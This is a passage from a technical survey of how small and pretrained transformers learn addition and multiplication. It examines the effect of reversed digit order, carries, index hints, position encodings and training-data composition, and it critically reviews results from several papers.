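| Third digit within one | 61.55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the reversed model, the third digit is the hundreds digit. It was never wrong by more than one, as expected from column addition, because the operand digits fix it to within a carry and a false tens digit can only make the model get that carry wrong. The model needs the answer's tens digit only when the operands' tens digits leave the carry undecided, which happens in roughly one sum in ten, yet random tens digits caused errors in almost one in five. It seems to use the written digit even when the operands already settle the carry.

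In standard order, the third digit is the ones digit, which depends only on the ones digits of the operands. Yet when the higher digits were random, the model got the ones digit wrong half the time, often by more than one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model has tied the last digit to the earlier digits in some complicated way.

This is some evidence for the different-algorithm reading, but a more ordinary possibility is that a wrong leading digit makes the model lose track of place value. Without padding, the sum of two three-digit numbers can have three or four digits, so the third digit written can be either the ones or the tens digit. Because of teacher forcing, the model was also never given an answer with a wrong digit during training. The test would be more informative with padded answers, where the third digit always has the same place value.

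### Longer operands and pretrained models

The advantage of reversed order grows with the length of the numbers. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with operands of up to five, seven and ten digits. Models trained on reversed order or scratchpads needed about the same number of examples each time, while models trained on standard order needed more and more. However, the reversed examples still had delimiters and the standard ones did not, so it is uncertain how much of the growing gap is due to order. The carry-burden reading predicts this trend, since the carry problem grows with length only in standard order.

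Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they took models that could add numbers of a given length and trained them further on data that included numbers one digit longer. With reversed order or a scratchpad, 1,000 to 5,000 of the longer sums were enough. With standard order, the models needed many more, and the longer the numbers, the more sums they needed. When the new data contained only four-digit sums, the standard-order model completely lost the ability to add shorter numbers, while the reversed-order model kept some of its ability to add one- and two-digit numbers.

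Models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text are a different case, because their training data already included numbers in standard order. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,000 examples each, with spaces between the digits so that every digit was a separate token. For the largest, Davinci, reversal raised accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8% to 66.0%. Reversal also improved addition and worsened subtraction in the two smaller models.

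When NanoGPT was trained from scratch on subtraction, reversing the digits of the result raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 99.6%. Subtraction itself is therefore not what held GPT-3 back. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 first had to unlearn writing results in the usual order. In support of this, a NanoGPT model trained on three-digit sums in one format learned four-digit sums fastest when the format stayed the same.

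But the same habit should have hurt addition, and reversal improved all three GPT-3 models there. After fine-tuning in standard order, Davinci was already good at subtraction but still poor at addition. Reversal may therefore help a pretrained model when its existing skill is weak and hurt it when that skill is strong, although two operations are too few to establish this.

### Sums longer than any in training

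Lee and colleagues' models could not add numbers of lengths they had not trained on, which suggests that they had not learned column addition as a general procedure. A reversed model trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers failed on two-digit and four-digit ones, and a standard-order model trained on numbers of up to seven digits failed on eight-digit ones.

In one of their scratchpad examples, the model made its mistake when copying the operands. It had been trained on numbers of up to three digits and was given 8465 + 3541. It copied the operands as 846 and 351, dropping a digit from each, then added these with the correct columns and carries to get 1197.

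*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of when such extensions succeed. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer does easily. Each line of a program translates into at most one layer, and there are no loops because a forward pass has a fixed depth. A program can compare the positions of two tokens or move from one token to its neighbour, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the prompt.

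Under the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if one set of weights can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program can express the solution, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. The last condition matters because a model tends to learn the simplest program that works on its training data, even if that program fails on other inputs.

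Ordinary addition does badly by this measure because a program has to calculate with positions to find the two operand digits that belong to each answer digit. In standard order, it must also pass carries from right to left while writing the answer from left to right. Without further help, the models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues solved the first problem with index hints, letters that mark the place of each digit. With hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. The model only has to match letters to find the digits to add. With the hints, Zhou and colleagues could write a RASP-L program for either order, but the one for standard order was much longer.

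Models trained on each digit order were tested on random sums and on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. On random sums, models of both orders extended to numbers longer than those they had trained on. On 50-digit sums with the longest chains, most reversed-order models were perfect once they had trained on numbers of more than 40 digits, while the standard-order models did not extend at all.

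They then stopped drawing the training operands at random. For each example, they first chose the length of the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then a sum that contained a chain of that length. With this training, standard-order models also generalized to longer numbers, including sums with the longest chains.

Long carry chains are very rare in random sums, so training on such sums does little to push a standard-order model beyond a rule with limited lookahead. In that sense, the model uses a different algorithm. But the same kind of model learned to follow long chains when its training data contained them, so the earlier failure came from the training data and not from a fixed limit on how many carries the model could resolve in one pass.

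Hattie Zhou and colleagues say that the conjecture is not fully formal, that it cannot predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will generalize, and that trained weights need not resemble the program. Program length also depends on who writes the program, since finding the shortest one for a task is probably infeasible.

### Order, hints and position encodings

Reversing the digit order does little or nothing on its own to help a model add numbers longer than those it was trained on. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) collects the earlier results, all of which were obtained with reversed answers but with different methods for helping the model keep track of positions.

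| Help with positions | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added well |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position encoding | 3 digits | 3 digits |
| No position encoding | 8 digits | 9 digits |
| No position encoding, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 11 digits |
| Index hints | 30 digits | 45 digits |
| Index hints, FIRE encoding with randomized positions | 40 digits | 100 digits |

The last row comes from *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024). A position encoding gives a transformer the position of each token. In FIRE, the model learns a function of the distance between two tokens, scaled to the length of the text. With randomized positions, the training examples use position numbers from a larger range than they need, so the model has already trained on the higher numbers when it is tested on longer sums. With 25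 million parameters and 30 million training examples, the best of ten models scored above 98% on 100-digit sums.

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues then removed the parts of their method one at a time. Without index hints, none of the position encodings they tried let the models add numbers longer than those in training, even in reversed order. Some of the models did poorly on 40-digit sums, which were within their training range. When models trained on up to ten digits made errors on 11-digit sums, they had often added digits next to the right ones.

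Removing reversed order did less damage. Every encoding did worse in standard order, but FIRE in standard order did as well as RoPE, an encoding common in large language models, did in reversed order, and FIRE declined only beyond about 60 digits. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues reverse both the operands and the answer, so switching to standard order changes the direction of the operands too.

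On this evidence, finding the right digits matters more than digit order when adding longer numbers. Digit order matters more for sums with very long carry chains, where index hints alone were not enough for the standard-order models. *Position Coupling* also fits this pattern, since its small models needed reversed answers to do well even with matching digits already paired.

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues think that accuracy with standard order and FIRE declines beyond 60 digits because carries have to travel further. This is doubtful if the test sums are random, because longer numbers rarely have much longer carry chains. Fewer than one in ten random 100-digit sums has a run of three or more undecided columns, and hundreds of thousands of the 30 million training sums would contain such a run. Trouble keeping track of digit positions could cause the same decline.

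Their error analysis supports this. On longer sums, mistakes were about equally common with and without a carry. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. These were reversed models, which don't have to work out carries in advance, so the finding doesn't extend to standard order.

All of these results depend heavily on chance. Ten models with FIRE, trained on the same data in the same order but from different random initial weights, were all perfect on lengths they had seen, but on 100-digit sums some were nearly perfect and others failed. Changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect. The 98% score comes from the best run, and a typical model does worse.

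*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) tries another way to provide the steps that addition needs. Its models run the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, and are trained only on the final answer. On a set of tasks that included addition, they generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines did. Such a model can pass a carry along internally, one repetition at a time, before it writes a digit.

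## Multiplication under the reversed order

Reversed order helps much less with multiplication than with addition. It suits long multiplication, which also starts from the lowest digit, but each column of a product takes far more work than a column of a sum. In experiments, reversal nearly solves multiplication by a single-digit factor. When both factors are long, models trained on reversed answers still fail unless they also get easier examples, written steps or extra training signals.

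### A product, column by column

A partial product is the product of one digit from each factor, so 87 × 96 has four. Ones times ones belongs in the ones column, ones times tens in the tens column, and tens times tens in the hundreds column.

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
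| Tens | 8 × 6 = 48, 7 × 9 = 63 | 111 | 4 | 115 | 5 | 11 |
| Hundreds | 8 × 9 = 72 | 72 | 11 | 83 | 3 | 8 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 8352. The tens column adds two partial products, which together use all four digits of the factors, and carries 11, whereas the carry in two-operand addition never exceeds 1.

With the columns numbered from the right as before, let tₖ be the total in column k, including the carry cₖ that enters it. Then

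tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + cₖ

sₖ = the last digit of tₖ

cₖ₊₁ = tₖ without its last digit.

The number of partial products in a column rises towards the middle of the answer and then falls. For two four-digit factors, the fullest column adds four partial products and uses all eight digits. Its total can reach 350, which makes the carry into the next column 35.

A reversed answer also reveals less about the carries in multiplication than in addition. In the hundreds column above, the partial product is 72 and the written digit is 3, so the incoming carry must end in 1. It could be 1 or 11, which would make the leading digit 7 or 8. To determine the carry, the model has to add up the partial products in the tens column again.

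With reversed digits, the model no longer has to compute carries from columns it has not yet written. It still has to sum many partial products in one forward pass, and to repeat some of that work for the next lower column to recover the carry.

### When one factor has a single digit

If one factor has a single digit, each column has only one partial product, and the carry is at most 8. The digit written in a column, together with the two digits multiplied there, therefore determines the carry that entered it. In reversed order, each new digit depends on at most four visible digits: two neighbouring digits of the long factor, the one-digit factor, and the answer digit just written.

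In standard order, distant carries matter more often in multiplication than in addition. In 47134 × 9, for example, the partial product in the hundreds column is 9, so any carry from the right pushes the total to 10 or more. If all digits are equally likely, checking the next lower column leaves the carry uncertain in 28% of cases, compared with 10% in addition. Checking a second column reduces these figures to 2.4% and 1%.

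In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a one-digit number. They trained for 5,000 steps with 64 examples per step and tested on 10,000 unseen problems. The factors were always in standard order. They also trained the same model to add five-digit numbers in standard order.

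| Attention heads | Addition, standard order | Product, standard order | Product, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 91.2% | 99.9% |

With three or more heads, reversal removed almost all the errors. Qiu and colleagues conclude from the attention patterns that the standard-order model attends to only three neighbouring digits of the long factor, too few to track a carry that travels further. In the reversed model, one head attends to the answer digits already written. When they replaced each head's output with its average, they found that one head in the reversed model mattered most for the partial product, another for the carry, and a third for passing the carry on.

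The three-digit limit is less certain than the patterns suggest, because the addition model's heads also focus on three neighbouring columns, yet with four or more heads that model made almost no errors. A model that used only three columns would get about 1% of random five-digit sums wrong.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also varied the number of layers. Its standard-order models with eight or twelve layers got about 95% of these products right, while its reversed-order models with two or more layers got at least 99.8%.

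### When both factors are long

The single-layer model scored 0% on products of two five-digit numbers, whether or not the answer was reversed. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues fixed some digits of the second factor at zero and let the others vary.

| Digits of the second factor that vary | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| Ones and ten-thousands | 16.8% | 22.0% |
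| Ones and tens | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Ones, tens and hundreds | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All five | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows most clearly that the reversed model is much less accurate where partial products overlap. If the second factor is 30007, for example, the products of the long number with the 7 and with the 3 overlap in only two columns of the answer. The model got 34.4% and 42.5% of the digits in those columns right, compared with at least 96% in every other column.

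When the ones and tens varied, the reversed model wrote the correct tens digit only 40.5% of the time. This is the second digit it writes, and the only carry into it comes from a single partial product. The model handled such carries almost perfectly when the second factor had one digit, so the difficulty must come from adding two partial products.

When all five digits varied, the six middle digits of the reversed answer were right between 9.5% and 13.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A model gains little from summing most of a column. The product of two random digits ends in 0 in 27 of 100 cases and in any other digit less often, so a model that summed everything else correctly but knew nothing about one partial product would get the answer digit right only about 27% of the time. In this respect the middle digits of a product are closer to the parity task of Abbe and colleagues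 than to addition, which may be why training makes so little progress on them.

With more layers, the order of the answer mattered a great deal:

| Layers | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

A reversed model with four layers did better than a standard-order model with twelve. But these models were probably also trained on a larger share of simple examples, in which only one digit of the second factor varies. In a separate comparison, Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy was 1.6% with greater depth alone, 8.7% with depth and reversal, and 99.9% when they also increased the share of simple examples. Depth and more simple examples without reversal gave 64.9%, exactly the score of the eight-layer standard-order model in the table.

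This casts doubt on part of the 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, which reports 0% accuracy with reversal alone, 79.1% with depth alone and 99.9% with both, and doesn't mention simple examples. The last two figures match the twelve-layer results from 2024. If the models are the same, depth and reversal were probably not enough by themselves.

### Failure with every number reversed

The clearest evidence that carry order is only part of the problem comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, in which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) wrote both factors and the product with the lowest digit first. They trained a two-layer transformer with four heads from random weights on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and training it for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not help. A model with twelve layers and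 eight heads did no better.

The models learned digits at both ends of the answer but never the four from the thousands to the millions place. (*Shattered Compositionality*, a 2026 paper on learning curves, likewise finds that models learn 40-digit by one-digit products from both ends, whatever the output order.) Bai and colleagues then varied one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the failed model, the scores for the middle digits did not respond properly to changes in the lower digits of the factors.

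The same small architecture succeeded with implicit chain-of-thought training. In this method, the training examples at first contain written steps between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48, 360, and the running sum 408. The researchers then remove the steps in stages, starting from the left, until only the question and the answer remain. The trained model wrote the product directly and solved all 1,000 test problems.

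Bai and colleagues partly worked out how this model multiplies. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at the current position in the text. In the second layer, heads collect the stored pairs needed for the answer digit being written. The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, and on the lower partial products that produce the carry. The model stores the pair a₂, b₀ at the position of b₀, for instance, and the pairs a₁, b₁ and a₀, b₂ at the position of b₂.

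A head first stores a weighted sum of the two digits' internal representations, which later parts of the network have to turn into a contribution to the answer. A linear readout from the second layer can recover the column total tₖ much more accurately in the successful model than in the failed one. The successful model also arranges the ten digits in a regular shape, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another.

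Since tₖ determines both the answer digit and the next carry, Bai and colleagues made predicting it a second training target. The model was given no written steps, but at each answer digit a linear readout from two attention heads had to predict tₖ. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy. Two layers are therefore enough for products of this size, and ordinary training fails because it does not find the solution.

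*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the problem involves distant digits only because the factors are written in a single line. If the partial products are in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby entries, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is a fair point about multiplication itself, but the grid also pairs the digits in advance. A transformer that reads a line of text has to learn to pair them, as the first layer of Bai's successful model does.

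### Easier examples as a test

Ordinary training failed even though every number was written lowest digit first, so settling carries too early cannot be the only difficulty in multiplication. Carries may still contribute, because multiplication produces larger carries that are harder to recover from the written digits. Bai and colleagues did not train a standard-order model for comparison, so their experiment does not measure how much reversal helps. It also does not show that ordinary training always fails, because all their examples multiplied two four-digit numbers.

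In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used a more varied training set. They trained GPT2-small, a twelve-layer model with 124 million parameters, from random weights on 300,000 products. Each factor was equally likely to have any length from one to five digits. Some formats padded the numbers with zeros so each digit always had the same position. The model wrote no intermediate steps.

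| Digits in the factors | Standard | Standard, padded | Reversed | Reversed, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 67% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | 8% | 73% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 59% | 2% | 100% |

Reversal alone was enough for the model to multiply three-digit factors but made almost no difference for five-digit ones. Adding reversal to padding raised accuracy from 59% to 100%. With factors of up to ten digits, it raised accuracy at the longest length from 0% to 94%. Carry order thus matters more as numbers get longer, provided the model can find the digits it needs.

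The combined format also worked well when the training factors had up to 15 digits, with accuracy of at least 99% for all lengths up to 12 × 12 and 84% for 15 × 15. When the training factors had up to 20 digits, the model struggled even with factors of four and five digits. Ruoqi Shen and colleagues suggest that more data or better settings might fix this. Each score comes from only 100 test problems, so small differences between scores mean little.

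They then changed how often one-digit factors occurred in the training data, but kept the answers reversed and the numbers padded. The shares in this table follow from the weights they used to sample the lengths.

| Training products with a one-digit factor | Accuracy on 5 × 5 | Accuracy on 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100% | 94% |
| 8% | 100% | 97% |
| 4% | 97% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the training data included no products with a one-digit factor, the model failed at long products despite the reversed answers, as Bai's models did. It solved only 63% of products of two two-digit numbers. Ordinary training succeeded when the data included enough products with a one-digit factor. This suggests that something other than carry order was holding the models back. The most likely explanation is that products with a one-digit factor teach the model single partial products, which it can then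 learn to combine.

Another experiment supports this explanation. It used answers that were reversed but not padded, a format in which the model had solved only 2% of five-digit products. Ruoqi Shen and colleagues replaced the second factor with its last digit in every third example, which raised accuracy to 17%. In another version, they kept the whole second factor in those examples but used a different symbol, which meant multiplying by the last digit only. For example, 22 and 89 under this symbol gave 198, written as 891. Accuracy on ordinary five-digit products rose to 98%. The second version presents a partial product in the same setting as the full problem, which seems to help the model connect the two. With factors of up to six digits, however, the model got almost no products of two five- or six-digit numbers right.

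### Writing the partial products out

A model that writes the partial products before the answer doesn't have to compute and add them all in one pass. It can work through a series of short products and sums, for which reversed order should help. In the 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues, a single-layer model that wrote out the product of the first factor and each digit of the second solved 80.2% of five-digit problems with the answer in standard order and 99.6% with it reversed. Without the written products, it scored 0% in both orders.

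Zhang-Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse That Number! Decoding Order Matters in Arithmetic Learning*, tested a similar idea on a pretrained model, Llama2-13B. Their method, Little-Endian Fine-Tuning, reverses all numbers, including the factors. It is named after the computing term for storing the lowest part of a number first. The model multiplies one factor by each digit of the other, starting with the lowest, and adds each result to a running sum. After every step it sets aside the lowest digit of the sum, which later steps can't change.

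The method reached 91.6% accuracy after three epochs on 5,000 training problems whose longer factor had 5 to 12 digits. A model trained on the same steps in standard order, with the same number of training tokens, reached 52.7%. The standard-order model was still improving by about ten percentage points per epoch, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Without written steps, the model did not learn to multiply in either order.

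Zhang-Li and colleagues also recorded where the first mistake occurred in each wrong solution. An earlier scratchpad method in standard order had 140 first mistakes in partial products and 236 in running sums, while their reversed-order method had 77 and 22. The largest improvement was in the sums, which is expected if reversal mainly helps with carries. But the two methods used different steps, and the reversed model may also have reused what it had learned from separate addition problems.

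*RevOrder* (Shen, Shen and Zhu, 2024) presents a related method and a measure of how much a model has to work out without writing it down. The measure counts sequential intermediate digits, which the model needs for the next digit but cannot find in the text so far. A problem's score is the largest number of such digits needed at any step. For 123 + 179 = 302 in standard order, the score is 2, because the leading 3 requires the carries from the tens and the ones. The score is at most 1 for any reversed sum and for any reversed product with a one-digit factor.

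The calculated maximum for the direct product of two n-digit numbers is 6n² + n digits. Multiplying by each digit requires up to n² digits for the working and n(n + 1) for the results, and adding these results requires up to 4n² more. The maximum is 100 for two four-digit numbers and 155 for two five-digit numbers. The calculation assumes standard digit order. Reversing a direct product would make some carries easier to recover but leave the partial products unwritten.

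The measure explains why direct multiplication is so much harder than addition, but it does not determine how many layers a model needs, because a transformer can compute many of these digits in parallel. Bai's two-layer model computed four-digit products directly, even though the count for them is dozens of digits.

*RevOrder* keeps the score at 1 by splitting the product into parts and writing each part in reverse. For 12 × 4567, the model writes 48000, 6000, 720 and 84 as 00084, 0006, 027 and 48. It adds these in pairs to get 00045 and 408, then adds the two results to get 40845, which is 54804 reversed. A model with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1.7 million arithmetic problems, solved all 1,000 test problems at each size, including 6 × 6, 8 × 4 and 16 × 1 digits.

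GOAT-7B, a larger model that also splits up products but writes the parts in standard order, scored 96.8% on 6 × 6 digits and 88.1% on 8 × 4. The comparison favours reversed order, but the two models also differ in pretraining, fine-tuning data and how they add the parts. Si Shen and colleagues also applied their format to the calculations inside school word problems, mostly without splitting up the products. Llama2-7B's multiplication accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.8%, though part of this gain may come from the extra arithmetic examples they added to the reversed training set.

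## Which digits a model learns first during training

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues tracked each answer digit separately during training. Their models learned the leading digit first and the ones digit last, whether answers were written in standard or reversed order, and they converged faster with standard order. Lee and colleagues argued that reversed order lets a model learn a simpler method, in which each column needs only its own digits and a carry. A model that learned this method as people do would instead master the ones digit first and work upwards.

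### Four operands, digit by digit

Zhao's models added four numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999. For example, 349+102+382+907=1740 is in standard order, and in reversed order the answer becomes 0471. Carries can be as large as 3, because four nines and a carry of 3 make 39. The main model was the same size as Lee and colleagues' model. It trained on a million sums for 200,000 steps, with 512 examples per step.

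In a blog post about *Shattered Compositionality*, co-author Yiqiao Zhong writes that the team had expected reversed order to be easier, for the same reason as Lee and colleagues.

In standard order, the model learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the ones digit after about 40,000. In reversed order, the errors fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them, starting with the thousands digit. For one reversed run, the paper marks transitions at 2,000, 40,000 and 176,000 steps.

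In either digit order, a model can guess the leading digit more accurately than the others before it learns to add. The leading digit can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and about 92% of random sums have a 1 or 2 in the thousands place. A fixed guess of 1 or 2 is therefore right almost half the time, compared with one time in ten for any other digit.

Zhao and colleagues varied the set-up in many ways, and the leading digit still came first:

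- They scrambled the answer digits into other orders.
- They packed many sums into one training text instead of giving each sum its own.
- They trained models with 20 million and 100 million parameters, which needed more steps than the small one.
- They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, in standard order. It solved none of the sums beforehand and had not reached full accuracy after 200,000 steps.

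Written working changed the order in which the model learned the digits only when it included the column totals. One format sorted the digits by place before giving the answer, so 811+856+239+313 became 100(8+8+2+3)+10(1+5+3+1)+1(1+6+9+3). The model needed about 10,000 steps instead of about 60,000, but still learned from the leading digit down. A second format also gave the column totals, 21, 10 and 19. With it, the model needed only about 1,000 steps, and after the leading digit it learned the other three almost together.

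With RoPE or T5's relative position encoding instead, the reversed models learned the upper three digits but not the ones digit, even after more than two million steps. They usually wrote a wrong first digit and then correct higher digits.

Such a model needs the carry but cannot be getting it by first working out the ones digit. It only has to determine whether the ones digits total at least 10, 20 or 30. A rough estimate of the total is often enough for that, whereas the last digit changes every time the total grows by one.

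Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the model's whole answers from the correct ones. The errors in a reversed run were roughly bell-shaped, and their range in the plots shrank from ±800 in the first 2,000 steps to ±100 at around 10,000 and ±20 at around 60,000. They conclude that the model approximates the sum and gradually refines it. The narrowing supports this, but the bell shape is weak evidence. The sum of four random digits is itself nearly bell-shaped, so a model that handled the upper digits well and ignored the ones digits would probably make errors of this shape too.

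### What one digit reveals about another

To explain the learning order, Zhao and colleagues measure how much a single operand digit reveals about each answer digit. Their measure is mutual information. For two random quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the result is in bits. It is zero when knowing X leaves the probabilities for Y unchanged, and positive otherwise.

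Adding two random digits, a and b, illustrates the idea. If a is 7, the ten possible values of b give sums ending in 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a is 2, they also give each ending exactly once. Knowing a therefore doesn't help predict the ones digit of the sum, and the mutual information between a and that digit is 0.

The leading digit of this small sum is the carry, and knowing a does help predict it. When a is 7, seven of the ten values of b produce a carry, but only two do when a is 2. On average, a provides 0.28 bits of information about the carry.

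Once the carry is known, a also becomes informative about the ones digit. If there is a carry, a 2 can only lead to an ending of 0 or 1, while a 7 can lead to anything from 0 to 6. Given the carry, a provides 0.42 bits about the ones digit. (These figures are plain arithmetic for the two-digit example and do not come from the paper.)

The theorem in *Shattered Compositionality* extends this to four random three-digit operands. With columns numbered from the right as before, let aᵢ be a digit of the first operand, sⱼ an answer digit and cᵢ₊₁ the carry out of column i. Then

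I(a₂; s₃) > 0

I(aᵢ; sⱼ) = 0 for every i, and j = 0, 1 or 2

I(aᵢ; sᵢ | cᵢ₊₁) > 0 for i = 0, 1 and 2.

The vertical bar in the third line means "given". The first line holds because a sum that includes a hundreds digit of 9 reaches 1,000 more often than one with a 0 in that place. For the second line, take a digit from the same column as the answer digit. The sum of the other three digits in that column is equally likely to end in any digit. Adding a fixed digit or a carry only rotates the ten possible endings, so they stay equally likely. For the third line, suppose a column produces no carry. A 9 in the column then forces the answer digit to be 9, whereas a 0 leaves other digits possible.

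On this account, the model learns the leading digit first because no other answer digit is related to any single operand digit. Once the model can predict the carry out of the hundreds column, the operands' hundreds digits help it predict the answer's hundreds digit. The same then happens in the tens column and finally in the ones column.

The same rotation argument shows that even three of the four ones digits give no information about the ones digit of the sum. The model therefore can't improve its prediction of that digit until it combines all four, much as in the parity task of Abbe and colleagues. This supports the account more strongly than the theorem about single digits does alone, because a transformer sees all the operand digits at once.

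Zhao and colleagues also estimated mutual information from the model's own predictions during training. For each digit, the estimate rose to the level in the data just as the loss and the error rate dropped. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that predicts a digit correctly will reproduce that digit's relationship to the operands, whatever method it uses. The estimate therefore has to rise at about the same time as the loss and the error rate drop.

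The theorem suggests a reason why standard order was faster, although Zhao and colleagues say only that the reversed format conflicts with the order in which the model tends to learn. Suppose that a model has written the 17 of 1740. The hundreds digits of the operands sum to 16, so the model can infer from the 7 that a 1 was carried from the tens column. That column must therefore total between 10 and 19, and by the third line of the theorem, knowing this makes the tens digits of the operands informative. In reversed order, the model writes the tens digit before the hundreds digit, so it has to estimate this carry itself. The digits it has already written instead show the carry into the column it writes next. That carry is more useful for exact column addition, but the carry out of the column, which standard order shows, may be more useful to a model that is still learning.

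### Training without the leading digit

Zhao and colleagues replaced one digit of every training answer with a random digit to test whether a model must learn the higher digits before it can learn the lower ones. If it must, randomizing the leading digit should prevent it from learning the lower digits.

| Digit replaced | Reversed order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | No lower digit learned after 400,000 steps | No lower digit learned |
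| Hundreds | Tens digit still wrong more than 20% of the time, ones digit not learned | Tens and ones digits learned about five times more slowly |
| Tens | All other digits learned | – |
| Ones | All other digits learned | – |

The first row is most striking for reversed order, where the thousands digit comes last in the text. Changing that digit cannot change the model's input when it predicts the ones digit, so it can affect that prediction only through the weights, which all positions share.

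Random digits might also harm learning simply by adding noise. In a later version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept all the answers correct and left only the thousands digit out of the loss. Error rates for the three lower digits stayed near 90% for 800,000 steps. When they left out the hundreds digit instead, error rates for the tens and ones digits stayed near 90%, and the thousands digit improved but was still often wrong. Learning the lower digits seems to depend on something the network learns from the higher digits, perhaps a sense of which digits are larger.

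These experiments are evidence against the simplest argument for reversal, which is that a function of only a few digits is easy to learn. The ones digit depends on four operand digits and no carry, but the model did not learn it from the lower digits alone, even when it wrote the ones digit first.

However, they do not confirm every step of the mutual-information account. The model still learned the ones digit when the tens digits were random. This randomness should have hindered it if it first had to learn to predict the carry into the tens. Long carry chains still link the ones column to the hundreds digit, but they provide a much weaker signal. The account therefore explains why the model learns the leading digit first more convincingly than it explains each later step.

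The hundreds row fits the explanation for the speed of standard order. When the hundreds digit is random, the model can't use it to infer the carry out of the tens column. Without that information, the standard-order model took about 125,000 steps to learn the tens digit and 200,000 to learn the ones digit, much closer to the reversed model's pace. But the random digits also removed useful training on the hundreds place, so the missing carry information may not be the only cause of the slowdown.

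### Products learned from both ends

In multiplication, the learning order was different. Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models learned from both ends at once, working down from the highest digits and up from the ones digit, which they learned quickly. This happened with standard, reversed and two scrambled digit orders, and also with 50-digit numbers.

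Mutual information offers a plausible reason. In a product, the last digit of the long factor reveals something about the last digit of the answer. If it is 0, the product ends in 0, and if it is 5, the product ends in 0 or 5. No carry enters the ones column to weaken this relationship. The model can therefore use size to learn something about the answer's leading digits, and the last digits to learn something about its final digits. In the later version's measurements, the model learned the relationships near both ends of the answer early in training, whichever order it wrote the digits in.

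### What differs from the two-operand experiments

Reversed order succeeds in two-operand addition, but models learn more slowly with it here. The experiments differ in several ways, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 2 | 4 |
| Largest carry | 1 | 3 |
| Training sums | Up to 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Choice of sums | Balanced by number of digits and carries | Uniformly random |
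| Main comparison | Accuracy with a given number of examples | Errors at each training step |

A format can need fewer examples but more training steps, so both results could hold even for the same task.

The method of choosing tokens during testing is another difference that can be ruled out. Zhao and colleagues chose each token at random, at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens a little more than the model's own probabilities do. This affects the test answers but not the training. They repeated the tests with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and found the same learning order.

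The greedy tests also included models trained on two operands, and these too learned from the highest digit down in both formats, so the number of operands does not explain the learning order. It could still explain the difference in speed, because Zhao and colleagues do not comment on which format converged sooner in these runs.

The number of possible digit combinations is a good candidate for why adding four operands is harder to learn than adding two. The ones digit depends on one of 100 pairs of digits with two operands, and on one of 10,000 combinations with four. Each combination occurs about 100 times in both training sets, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the difficulty. Larger carries are a less likely cause, because the ones digit was learned last and no carry enters its column.

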